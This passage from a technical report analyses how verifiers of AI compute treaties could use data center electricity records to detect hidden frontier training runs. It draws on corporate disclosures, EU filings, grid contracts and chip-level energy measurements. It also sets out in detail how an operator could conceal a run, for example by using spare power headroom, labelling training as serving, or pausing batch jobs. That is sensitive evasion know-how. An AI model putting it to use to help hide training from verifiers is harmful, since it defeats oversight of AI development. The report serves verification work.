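The same run is much easier to see at one location. A 90-day run at 400 MW uses more electricity than 21 of Microsoft's 29 listed locations each used in the year to June 2025, so adding it to any of those 21 would have more than doubled the location's electricity use for the year. The same is true of a 150 MW run at 17 of the locations.

A run is less conspicuous at the largest locations. In Boydton, Virginia, a 150 MW run would raise the year's 3.11 TWh by 10%, which is less than the company's normal yearly growth, and a 400 MW run would raise it by 28%. An outsider also needs at least two years of figures to see an increase. Microsoft has just begun to publish this list, so the comparison will be possible only if it publishes it again next year.

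One year's electricity figures can rule out some sites. Thirteen of the 29 locations used less than 0.06 TWh, roughly the minimum for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's B200 chips in the 16-bit format. None of those thirteen could have hosted such a run alone, if the figures are right and no run took place during commissioning. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's main figures but not the location list.

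A verifier can also use the location figures to check the size that a company declares for its sites:

*average use of capacity = yearly energy ÷ (declared capacity × 8,760 hours)*

If Microsoft told a verifier that its Boydton data centers had a combined capacity of 300 MW, the formula would give an impossible 118%, so the declaration would have to be wrong. At 500 MW the result would be 71%, within the 60 to 80% that Epoch AI considers typical. At 1,000 MW it would be 36%, and the verifier would have reason to ask whether much of the capacity was new or idle, or whether the site was generating power that the published figure left out.

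This check works because Microsoft published the electricity figures for investors and the public. If it later understated a site's capacity to a verifier, it would contradict its own report.

### The European data center filings

The Energy Efficiency Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/1791, covers data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), except those that serve only defence and civil protection. Each H100 uses about 1,270 watts, including its share of the server, so 500 kW can power about 390 chips. At 35% of their 16-bit speed, those chips would take about 85 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than twenty years to perform 10²⁶. A training run at a single site below the threshold could therefore be a concern only under the strictest proposed treaty.

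Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364, which the European Commission adopted in March 2024, sets out what operators must file. The first filings were due by 15 September 2024. Later filings are due by 15 May each year, starting in 2025, and cover the previous calendar year. They come sooner than the companies' own reports, but a run that ended in March 2025 would still not appear in a filing until May 2026.

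For each site, operators file the installed power of the computing equipment, the energy that equipment used and the energy the whole site used. They also file water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic into and out of the site. The Commission uses these indicators to calculate PUE and other measures for comparing how efficiently data centers run, which does not require it to know what they compute. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international efficiency standards for data centers also do not distinguish AI computing from other uses.

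Data traffic is the indicator most closely related to the kind of work a site does, because serving a model means constantly exchanging data with users. But it is weak evidence, because text answers take up little data, and video or file storage at the same site can produce far more traffic than a chatbot with millions of users.

The figures for installed power and equipment energy would be more useful. Together they show the average share of its rated power that the equipment used, excluding cooling, which varies with the weather. An authority could repeat the capacity check for all of a company's European sites, including many that it leases. However, a yearly average would still dilute the effect of a 90-day run.

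The public can't use the filings to make these checks because the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU, and the regulation keeps the indicators of individual data centers confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the same information, but it exempts trade and business secrets. Tanner and colleagues expect the filings to produce a dataset that analysts could use to infer how AI-driven growth affects electricity demand. National totals would be enough for that, but a verifier needs figures for each site.

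Even a verifier with full access to the European filings would miss most of a large American cloud company's data centers. Microsoft's nine listed locations in the EU used 3.5 TWh, or 22% of the electricity used by the data centers it owns. A training run in Virginia or Iowa would not appear in the filings.

Specialist developers build and operate many campuses and lease them to hyperscalers. According to Tanner and colleagues, this makes it hard to attribute responsibility for energy demand. The operator of a building may file its energy figures while a tenant decides what the chips compute. To add up one company's European load, the verifier would have to match filings with leases.

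According to its title, the regulation is the first phase of a common rating scheme for data centers. A later phase could add indicators that a verifier would want.

### Energy figures in AI model documentation

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these disclosure schemes that covers training. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This must include the computing used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, providers are asked for the energy used in training and a benchmark of the computation used in serving, according to Tanner and colleagues.

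The AI Office could use these figures to check a provider's declared energy use against its declared FLOP. A provider that declared 10²⁶ FLOP and 0.02 TWh would have to explain how its run used a third or less of the 0.06 to 0.09 TWh expected on B200 chips. The check fails if the provider calculated the energy from the FLOP count, which the Act allows when energy consumption is unknown, because the two figures will then agree even if the FLOP count is false.

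The bigger limitation is that the duty applies only to models that a provider places on the EU market. A company that trained a model secretly, or used it only internally, might never produce the documentation. A verifier could use the declared energy of known training runs to account for part of a company's electricity use, but would still have to explain the rest. Outside this scheme, Tanner and colleagues find few if any requirements for companies to disclose training energy in a consistent and verifiable way.

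### What would make the reports more useful

Monthly electricity figures for each location would help a verifier most. Boydton draws 355 MW on average, so a 150 MW run raises its figure for a full month of the run by 42%, but its yearly figure by only 10%. Operators already receive monthly bills for many sites, so reporting these figures would cost little.

Reports should also cover leased sites and name the company that uses the computing there. Without this, a verifier cannot locate the electricity behind more than half of Microsoft's total. Reports should count electricity generated on site, too. Google generated only 0.02 TWh on site in 2025, a sixteenth of what a 150 MW run uses. But it has since acquired the developer Intersect Power, and New Project Media expects Google to use more on-site generation.

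Separate figures for accelerators would remove ordinary servers from the comparison, but companies would need common rules for dividing up the electricity used by shared equipment such as cooling and network switches. A working group at the engineering association IEEE is developing a standard, P7100, for measuring AI's environmental impact. According to Tanner and colleagues, it will cover both training and serving and will distinguish AI computing from general-purpose computing.

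With such a standard, companies could report how much energy they used for training, experiments and serving. An operator could still hide a run by recording its energy under serving, and the yearly total would be correct. But the verifier would have a specific claim to test, such as 2 TWh of serving at a named site between April and June, and could compare it with the number of requests served, the scheduler's records and the site's power meter readings.

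## Would the meter notice if chips were moved from serving users to training?

A meter at the facility would probably show a change if a whole hall stopped serving users and began training a model, because training continues through the night, while serving slows when users are asleep. The change would be largest at a lightly used hall, and the average draw at a busy one might rise by only a tenth. The company's total electricity use would hardly change. Nobody could identify the cause from the meter alone, since batch jobs and research also run around the clock.

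### What one server draws

*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) divides an accelerator's serving work into heavy computing while the chip reads a prompt, lower power use while it writes the answer, and idle time. A training run has far less idle time, but when chips are busy, measurements mostly don't show training using much more power than serving.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government lab, recorded ten times a second. Each server has four H100s and two ordinary processors, which have a combined rating of 3,520 watts, and draws 420 watts when idle. When a server answered a steady stream of requests with the language model Llama-3 70B, its draw rose with the number of requests and leveled off at about 2,800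 watts, 80% of the combined rating.

The training jobs in the study were small, using at most 64 H100s to adapt an existing language model and train an image generator. Their power draw swung widely. Sixteen servers training the image generator drew between 12 and 48 kW together, or 750 to 3,000 watts each.

Heavier training draws power more steadily. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power of a server with eight H100s once a minute while it trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. The server peaked at about 8.4 kW and had a median of 7.92 kW, 78% of the manufacturer's 10.2 kW rating. The same server drew a median of 4.68 kW while training an image classifier, and 6.26 kW when the classifier processed more images at a time. A verifier therefore can't tell the kind of work from the power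 level, because median power for training alone ranged from 46 to 78% of the rating.

Serving chips also use a lot of power while they wait. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs in an academic cluster for 31 days. Pauses of at least five seconds, in which a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing, accounted for 48% of the energy used by serving jobs and 6% of the energy used by training jobs. When the team replayed five records of requests to commercial services, the pauses accounted for 7 to 65% of the energy. A serving hall's power therefore falls by a smaller percentage at night than its requests do, and switching the hall to training raises its useful computing by a larger percentage than its electricity use.

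Switching a hall from serving to training would also change its short peaks in power use. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier study of cloud clusters, by Patel and colleagues, in which synchronized peaks during training reached about 97% of the power budget, while peaks during serving reached about 79%. On those figures, the switch would raise the hall's highest peaks by about 18% of its power budget.

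*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs that can either serve users or train models. Meta sized the site's power supply for pre-training, the main phase of a training run, because it uses the most power. It also capped each GPU at 960 watts, 80% of the chip's maximum, and raised the cap to 1,020 watts after tests. A site built this way can switch from serving to training without a larger grid connection, so a verifier can't count on the operator asking the utility for more power as a warning.

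### From one server to a whole site

Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a year at two sites, minute by minute, leaving out cooling. One site had 10 MW of servers for training and fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model), with job patterns from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. The other had 1 MW of servers answering coding and conversation prompts, with request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

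With every server occupied, the training site drew 73% of its rated power and the serving site drew 80%. On these figures, a full serving hall would draw slightly less power after it switched to training. Power use would rise only during hours when the serving chips would otherwise have been idle.

The table scales both sites to 100 MW of rated server power. The change in the fourth column is the difference between the two simulations. The last column gives the share of requests that the serving site could not answer while keeping responses under about ten seconds.

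| Servers in use while serving, yearly average | Average draw while serving | Draw with all servers training | Change | Requests not answered while serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 MW | 73 MW | +47 MW | 0% |
| 40% | 39 MW | 73 MW | +34 MW | 0% |
| 60% | 53 MW | 73 MW | +20 MW | 3% |
| 80% | 66 MW | 73 MW | +7 MW | 15% |

The training figure may be too low for a frontier run, since it comes from small jobs. If a large run held the 78% that Latif and colleagues measured, each change would be 5 MW bigger. How busy the serving chips were beforehand still matters far more. Vercellino and colleagues expect serving sites to run at lower average use than training sites, because users won't wait in a queue. That would put a typical serving hall in the upper rows of the table.

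### Moving a 100 MW hall

Suppose a hall that can draw 100 MW averages 60% of that while serving users and 90% once it starts training. Its average draw rises by 30 MW, from 60 to 90 MW. In the table, that increase corresponds to a hall whose servers were in use about half the time.

Whether a verifier would notice depends on how much the hall's load varied before the chips were moved. In the simulation, the draw of a serving site with 60% of its servers in use had a standard deviation of 15 MW per 100 MW, and it was at least 27 MW above its average for a tenth of the year. A month of readings that average 30 MW higher than usual is therefore much stronger evidence of a change than a single hourly reading that high, because the daily ups and downs cancel out over the month.

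Production data suggest that the load of real AI fleets may vary much less. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Li (2026) studied a 185-day record of 155,410 GPUs run by the Chinese company Alibaba. The record has no power readings, so Li modeled the load from hourly chip use and estimated an average of 55.8 MW, with a plausible range of 46 to 69 MW. The difference between a day's highest and lowest hourly loads averaged 3.4 MW, or 6% of the load. A 30 MW step would be almost nine times as large. But these GPUs were used for training as well as serving and were spread over 17 clusters, so the load of a single hall that only served users would probably fluctuate more.

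Li's model also shows that a jump in load often has an ordinary cause. The load was 39% higher in the last week than in the first, and it grew in jumps as Alibaba added capacity. A verifier who saw a hall's load jump would first have to rule out new machines as the cause.

Switching one hall from serving users to training would not stand out in the company's total electricity use. Google's data centers averaged 4.8 GW in 2025, and the 30 MW added by the switch is 0.6% of that. The average was about 1.35 GW higher than the year before, or 26 MW of growth a week, so the switch would look like eight days of normal expansion. A 400 MW run would need four such halls, which would add 120 MW. That is 2.5% of Google's average, or about a month's growth.

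The four halls would draw 360 MW during the run, but they were already drawing 240 MW to serve users. The verifier would have to detect an increase of only 120 MW at their meters, one third of the run's power draw.

### What happens to the daily curve

The reading before dawn is a better place to look than the average. Suppose the hall drew 40 MW before dawn and 80 MW in the evening while it served users, and draws 90 MW at all hours once it trains. The reading before dawn rises by 50 MW and the evening reading by 10 MW. Weekend readings should change as well, since the simulated serving site was busiest from Monday to Friday.

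Hourly readings are enough for this comparison. Li notes that public power records of single servers suggest that power draw in the lowest 15 minutes of an hour is often 91 to 97% of the hour's average, so 15-minute readings would usually add little. Meters that sample many times a second can detect the rhythm of training iterations, which is a different kind of evidence.

A flat curve is ambiguous, however, because several ordinary activities produce one. The simplest is running a busy service. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues with 80% of servers in use, the year's highest load was 1.21 times the average at the serving site and 1.24 times the average at the training site. The two sites were practically the same by this measure.

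Batch serving can also keep GPUs busy without any training. A company may run a model over millions of documents with no user waiting, and schedule the work for hours when chips are free. *WattGPU* (2026), which compares the power use of 42 language models, reports that most GPUs stay close to 100% busy in this mode and draw close to their rated power, whichever model they run. *Valve* (2026) describes a system that mixes batch and live serving on 8,045 GPUs in production. Over one week, the GPUs spent an average of 34.6% of their time on batch work that the system had fitted around live requests. The operator gained the equivalent of 2,170 extra GPUs.

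Mixing live serving with queued jobs has the same effect. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated a shared site using records of 98,000 jobs from an MIT computing center and 44 million requests to Azure. Live requests got chips first, and queued jobs ran on whatever was left. At intermediate mixtures, the total load was often steadier than with either kind of work alone.

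Power still jumped sharply from one 15-minute reading to the next in those mixtures, because a burst of live requests affects power almost immediately. A verifier might therefore suspect a hall if both its daily curve and these jumps disappeared. This inference from the simulation has a weakness, because the jumps also shrink when a serving site is so busy that extra requests can't raise its power any further.

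Research computing can look like a hidden training run, and it can also look like serving users. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) analyzes an MIT cluster with 448 older Nvidia GPUs. Jobs longer than a day took 70% of its computing time, so the load rose when one started and stayed higher until it ended. In one month the number of GPUs in use rose about 40%, from about 250 to about 350, though nobody was hiding anything. Research can also have a daily rhythm, so a daily curve doesn't prove that a hall is serving users. At the simulated training site, people submitted more jobs after 8 a.m., and the load followed when the site was moderately busy.

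Moving chips between kinds of work is routine, too. Li found that within an Alibaba cluster, the load from one type of work tended to fall when the load from another rose. The cluster's total load varied about a third less than it would have if the loads had varied independently.

The distinction between training and serving is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, which now follows pre-training for many models, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favor the successful attempts. The attempts themselves are inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, while pre-training the same model took 6,144 GPUs and 22 days. During reinforcement learning, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs ran the model for every GPU that updated it. Roughly 80 to 84% of the chips were therefore doing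 the same kind of computation as a batch service, and the power readings would probably be similar.

How useful the load curve is depends on what the operator has declared. If the operator told the verifier that a hall answers live chat requests from one region, a month in which power use doesn't fall at night contradicts that declaration. A flat load is consistent with a declaration of batch serving or research.

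### Where the users' requests go

When a hall switches to training, its users' requests have to go to other chips, wait longer or go unanswered. No published study seems to have tested whether outsiders could detect this, so the estimates below are inferences from the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues.

If a company has four serving halls, each with 100 MW of servers and 60% of them in use, and moves one hall to training, the other three must have 80% of their servers in use to handle the same requests. In the simulation, this raises the share of unanswered requests from 3% to 15%. The simulation counts any request above the limit as lost, but a real service could queue it and answer late.

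Electricity use also rises in the other three halls, which take on the displaced requests. Each goes from 53 to 66 MW, while the training hall goes from 53 to 73 MW. The total for all four rises by 59 MW, from 212 to 271 MW, which is about three times the increase at the training hall alone. If the company turned the displaced requests away instead, the total would rise by only 20 MW, but its users would notice. A verifier with meters on all the serving halls therefore has a better chance of detecting the training than one who meters a single site.

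In a large fleet, if thirty other halls took over the requests from a hall switched to training, each would go from 60% to 62% of its servers in use and draw about 1 MW more, and users would probably notice nothing. But even the largest companies have a limited number of spare AI chips. A 250 MW run would have taken about 43% of the chips that Google DeepMind may have had for serving at the end of 2025. If 60% of those chips had been in use, the 57% left for serving could not have handled all the requests even at full use. The company would have had to turn users away, borrow chips from other parts of Google or take the capacity from something other than serving.

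An operator moving chips to training could first pause low-priority jobs, which the scheduler may interrupt. In Li's model of Alibaba's GPUs, these jobs drew 20% of the power used by all work. Customers would get their batch results late, but the chatbot would stay as fast as before. Slower chat responses are therefore an unreliable sign of a training run that uses only a small share of the fleet.

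Moving chips to training could also show up in the market, because a company short of serving chips might raise prices, tighten message limits, or rent more capacity. Companies also do these things when a service becomes popular, so a verifier could not treat a new rental contract as evidence of hidden training. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is securing more capacity because demand for its models is growing quickly.

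Response times are easier to check. A verifier could send the same test prompts to a public service every hour and record how long the answers take, without the operator's cooperation. If answers slowed in the same week that one hall's pre-dawn load rose by 50 MW, the verifier would have good reason to ask what that hall was doing, though a successful product launch could also cause both.

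## How much unused power capacity do existing data centers have?

An operator could train a model without taking chips away from users by installing new ones, if the site has spare power. Clusters that serve users leave about a fifth of their provisioned power unused even at their busiest, while training clusters leave almost none. Grid records from Texas and Virginia show data centers drawing less than half of the power that utilities have approved or contracted, but much of the difference is probably for halls that don't have servers yet.

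### Why a site draws less than its provisioned power

Planners often start from the rating on each machine, which is more than the machine ever draws because manufacturers typically calculate it by adding up the worst case for every component. Fan, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, tested a Google server rated at 251 watts, and their most demanding programs never pushed it above 145. AI servers come closer to their ratings. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, measured at most 5,700 watts from an Nvidia server rated at 6,500.

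Operators also reserve power capacity for failures. In the typical design that Fan and colleagues describe, power arrives by two independent routes, so the servers keep running if one fails. If either route must be able to carry the whole load alone, neither can normally run above half its capacity. A verifier should not count the unused half as headroom, because an operator who used it would lose the protection. Each rack can also have a smaller reserve. Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Latif and colleagues tested their H100 server, supplies 70 kW to racks of five such servers with a combined rating of 51 kW. Six servers at their measured maximum would also draw 51 kW, so each rack could take another server and keep the same margin.

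The machines in a large group rarely all peak at the same moment. In Google's search cluster, some racks of 40 machines reached 98% of their combined peak, but the whole cluster of about 5,000 never passed 93%. Some capacity also goes unused because equipment comes in fixed sizes. A 2.5 kW circuit can feed four 520-watt servers but not five, so 17% of its capacity is left over.

Finally, companies build before they have customers. According to *Data Center Forecasting*, a set of slides from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, data center operators prefer to have the infrastructure in place ahead of the load. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power to others, compete for the same tenants, so several may reserve capacity for a load that only one will get.

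### Oversubscription

Suppose a hall has a power budget of 1,000 kW and each rack has a rating of 50 kW. A cautious operator installs 20 racks. Tests then show that no rack draws more than 40 kW, so 25 would fit. If the racks also peak at different times, and the hall as a whole never exceeds 85% of their combined peak, the operator can install 29:

*29 racks × 40 kW × 0.85 = 986 kW*

The hall is now oversubscribed. If all 29 racks peaked together, they would draw 1,160 kW, 16% over the budget, and could trip the circuit breakers. The operator therefore needs power capping, software that lowers the chips' power limits when the load nears the budget.

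With 20 racks, the same hall would peak at 680 kW and have 320 kW of headroom, compared with 14 kW of headroom with 29 racks. A verifier who knows only the provisioned power can't tell these two cases apart.

A training run makes the racks peak together, so the 85% no longer applies. An operator who moved the full hall to training would have to hold each rack to about 34 kW, 14% below its peak. Training performance would fall by a smaller percentage, since Ardestani and colleagues project that lowering a GB200's power limit by 17%, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, reduces its training performance by only 5%. Oversubscription therefore does little to prevent an operator from switching a hall to training.

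Operators have a strong financial reason to fill their buildings. In 2007, a data center cost $10 to $20 to build for each watt of computing equipment it could power, while a year's electricity for that watt cost about $0.80. *Dynamo* (2016) describes a power-capping system that let Facebook use 8% more of the power capacity at one of its data centers. According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), oversubscription is now universal in data centers, though serving AI models leaves much more room for it than training them does.

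### Measurements inside data centers

Google's 2007 study estimated power use over about six months from how busy the processors were. Three clusters running search, email and batch jobs peaked at 86 to 93% of the combined peak power of their machines. A whole data center peaked at 72% and averaged 60%, partly because some machines were waiting for repair or belonged to services that were not yet fully running. Google could have added 39% more machines there without exceeding the power budget.

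Patel and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, compared training and serving clusters at a large cloud provider. Power use peaked at 97% of the power budget in training and 79% in serving, leaving headroom of 3% and 21%. Individual servers reached similarly high peaks in both. But in a serving cluster, each server peaks when it reads a new prompt, and prompts arrive at different times, so the servers don't all peak at once.

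The team then simulated a serving cluster with power capping and found room for 30% more servers with little loss of performance. That slightly exceeds the unused capacity, since 1.3 times 79% is 103%, so capping has to cut the excess. The measurements come from an older generation of chips, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

Ardestani and colleagues give the most detailed account for current hardware, describing a 150 MW Meta site that shows how little unused power capacity a modern AI cluster can have. Power reaches the equipment through 60 main switchboards, each with a limit of about 3 MW. Meta raised the computing equipment it plans for per switchboard from 2.5 MW to 2.7 MW for the new cluster. A rack of 36 GPUs would draw 72 kW with every component at its maximum, but Meta budgeted 49 kW. At their maximum, the site's roughly 2,300 GPU racks would draw 166 MW, more than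 the site can supply. Software limits power use when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit.

Even so, 5 to 10% of the power was stranded in places where Meta could not easily use it. The average switchboard had about 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. Meta could move some supporting equipment to even this out, but moving the GPU racks was impractical because it would have meant laying much of the optical fiber again. Ardestani and colleagues say that power is now scarcer than accelerators, which gives operators even more reason to use what is left.

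### Drawn and contracted load on the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, gave researchers meter data from 54 data centers up to August 2025. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues found that the sites drew on average 20% of their approved power during their first 1,000 days, rising to 30% by day 2,000. Even their peak use seldom reached the approved level. The sample may not represent new AI campuses well, since it includes cryptocurrency mines and some of the sites had been running for almost six years.

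Other sites have a connection but are not yet operating. ERCOT reported in April that 5.9 GW of large loads, mostly data centers, were operating and that another 3.2 GW had approval to draw power but were not yet operational (*Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026). The 5.9 GW is the sum of the highest load each site has ever reached, so it leaves out any unused capacity at the sites already running.

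Virginia's figures are similar. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center business, told the regional grid operator that the company's data center customers had contracts for 9.8 GW of connected capacity in July 2025. When the grid was busiest that year, they drew a combined 4 GW, or 41% of that capacity.

The table brings these figures together. The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study divides by a different kind of capacity.

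| Facilities | Percentage of | Highest draw | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Google data center, 2007 | Combined real peak of its machines | 72% | 60% |
| Cloud training clusters, 2024 | Provisioned power | 97% | no figure |
| Cloud serving clusters, 2024 | Provisioned power | 79% | no figure |
| Meta's 150 MW cluster, 2025 | Switchboard limits | 90–95% (planned) | no figure |
| 54 Texas data centers, to 2025 | Approved grid connection | seldom 100% | 20–30% |
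| Dominion's data center customers, 2025 | Contracted capacity | 41% | no figure |

The grid figures are lower because a contract can cover buildings that are half empty or unfinished. Unused contracted capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many more chips an operator could switch on next month.

### What a verifier loses when a site has headroom

A new grid connection creates records years before the site draws any power. Dominion's customers first sign an engineering agreement and pay a $250,000 deposit for a study that takes 9 to 12 months. They then sign a construction agreement and pay deposits on equipment, which Dominion typically refunds when the power comes on about three years later. Before the power comes on, they must also sign a service agreement that states the contracted capacity. A verifier with access to these contracts could have almost four years' warning. In Texas,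 ERCOT conducts its own review of connections of 75 MW or more.

An operator who adds accelerators within an existing connection needs none of this, so there is no application to find or new substation to see from above. The utility also has no reason to ask questions, because the customer has already contracted for the power.

Applications are weak evidence because developers ask for far more capacity than they build. ERCOT's list of proposed large loads had reached 445.8 GW by April 2026, and the applicants behind 72% of that had not submitted any studies. Building a substation is a more reliable sign because it costs money and takes a long time.

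The added load still passes through the facility's meter. If a 150 MW site averaged 90 MW while serving users, a training run that used another 31.5 MW would raise its average by 35%. It would be hard to tell what caused the increase, because sites also fill up over time. In the Texas sample, the average load rose by half between the early and later years, and no one suspected a hidden run. Dominion has metered its data center customers since 2013, so a verifier working with the utility could compare a site's growth with its past growth and with growth at similar sites. This might involve only a few companies, because 7 of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounted for 72% of demand in the first part of 2025, according to Dominion Energy (2025).

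### How much training the spare power could support

Spare power can't train anything without chips to use it and cooling to remove the heat. The number of accelerators an operator could add is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

- the spare power divided by the power each accelerator needs
- the number of accelerators that the spare cooling can handle
- the number of accelerators the operator can get delivered

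The next table estimates the limit set by power for a 150 MW site, assuming the operator adds GB200s. Dividing Meta's 150 MW by its 83,000 GPUs gives 1.8 kW per GPU, including cooling and networks. Meta projects that a GB200 trains 2.4 times as fast as an H100. If the H100 achieves 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, one GB200 performs about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.

| Use of the 150 MW site | Spare power | GB200s it could run | FLOP in 90 days |
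|---|---|---|---|
| Packed as tightly as Meta's cluster | 9.6 MW | 5,300 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving users, peak at 79% | 31.5 MW | 17,400 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Average draw of 30%, as in Texas | 105 MW | 58,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

A serving site of this size would have just enough spare power to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US reporting rule, in 90 days. The last row overstates the spare power an operator could use because it is based on average rather than peak draw and assumes that every hall is finished.

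Cooling may lower these limits. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so every extra megawatt of computing adds about a megawatt of heat to remove. Meta set aside 300 kW per switchboard for cooling and other mechanical systems, and in summer these systems briefly needed more than planned. Some of the spare capacity a verifier measures in winter will therefore be gone in summer. GB200s also need liquid cooling, and Meta's site had no chilled water to supply it, so its engineers placed two cooling racks beside each GPU rack. At that ratio, 17,400 GB200s would take up about 480 GPU racks and 970 cooling racks, which an older hall may not have the floor space for. Any cooling equipment the operator had to add outdoors could appear in satellite images.

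The network can also limit how many GPUs a data center installs. Meta had enough power for about 86,000 GPUs but installed 83,000, partly because its network switches could connect only a certain number.

The remaining limit is the supply of chips. The 17,400 GB200s in the second row would provide as much computing as about 42,000 H100s. Outside estimates are too rough to reveal a purchase of that size, since Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind alone is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide. A verifier would therefore need an inventory of the accelerators at the site. If inspectors confirmed that only 5,000 GB200s had arrived since their last count, they would know that the new chips could perform at most about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, however much unused power the site had.

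## How much hidden computing can a total energy reading rule out?

An inventory of accelerators limits how much a site could compute, but an energy reading only loosely indicates how much it did compute. The Nvidia A100 was the company's main AI chip before the H100. Even if a verifier knows how much energy one A100 used and how much declared work it did, the chip could also have done hidden work equal to up to 1.16 times its capacity in the format of the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues derived this limit and measured its inputs on A100s. Further checks could lower it to about 0.06, but some of them aren't possible yet.

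### Why one total fits many amounts of computing

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed estimating how much computing a chip has done by multiplying its power by the number of operations it does per unit of energy and adding up the results over time. They warned that a reading might give only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving.

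The energy of one operation is measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that does a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each draws 1 watt for them. Most of this energy goes into switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1, and the amount of switching varies with the work.

To measure the variation, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, in 60 variants. The most efficient variant used 0.786 pJ per operation and the least efficient used 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. The table shows how much each factor contributed when the others stayed fixed.

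| Factor | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit to 8-bit) | 13.5 |
| Values of the data | 1.88 |
| Location of the data in memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage, which follows clock speed | about 1.5 (estimated) |

Longer number formats use more energy because more circuits switch. The values matter because multiplying zeros leaves most circuits unchanged, while random numbers flip about half the bits at each step. Where the numbers were stored had little effect here because the chip did many operations on each number it fetched. The team expects a larger effect in work that uses memory more heavily.

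Clock speed affects energy use only indirectly, through voltage. At the same voltage, a chip that runs twice as fast draws twice the switching power but finishes in half the time, so it uses the same switching energy. But faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The team could not set the clock on its machines, so it estimated this effect by assuming that voltage varies by 10% in either direction.

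Other measurements on A100s support both the data and the voltage figures. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that power varied by up to 67% when only the values in a matrix multiplication changed. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the version that drew more power also ran about 4% slower, so each operation took roughly 74% more energy.

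For voltage, the review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) cites a test in which lowering an A100's power cap from 250 to 150 watts cut the energy used for serving by 33 to 35%. The same work therefore took about 1.5 times as much energy at the higher cap. This matches the estimate, though the comparison also includes the chip's idle power.

### The energy cap and the time cap

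Number format is by far the largest factor, so Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm the format of the declared work as well as its amount. In their main case the declared work uses a 16-bit format. Three quantities remain uncertain:

- Each declared operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.
- The chip's overhead, the power it draws even when it computes nothing, is between 59.8 and 101.0 watts.
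- Each hidden operation costs at least 0.51 pJ.

The overhead range comes from 25 readings of an idle chip. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had started, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy computing. The team widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the team kept a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window and added increasing amounts of other work. Energy use rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ for each extra 8-bit integer operation. The 0.51 pJ figure is the low end of that estimate. The estimate leaves out the overhead, which the chip would have drawn anyway.

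The first cap on hidden work comes from energy. An honest operator's work might cost 2.19 pJ per operation on a chip with high overhead, so the verifier can't raise an alarm at any total up to that level. If the work really cost 1.10 pJ and the overhead was low, the difference could have paid for hidden operations:

*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × 1.09 pJ + 41.2 watts × time) ÷ 0.51 pJ*

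The second cap comes from time, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit operations, so it could do twice as many 8-bit operations in the same free time. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar check, which they call compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

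Hidden work has to satisfy both caps, so the smaller one is the limit. Dividing each by the chip's 16-bit capacity gives two short formulas, where *h* is the share of that capacity used by declared work:

*energy cap = 2.14 × h + 0.26*

*time cap = 2 × (1 − h)*

| Declared use of the chip | Energy cap | Time cap | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
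| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
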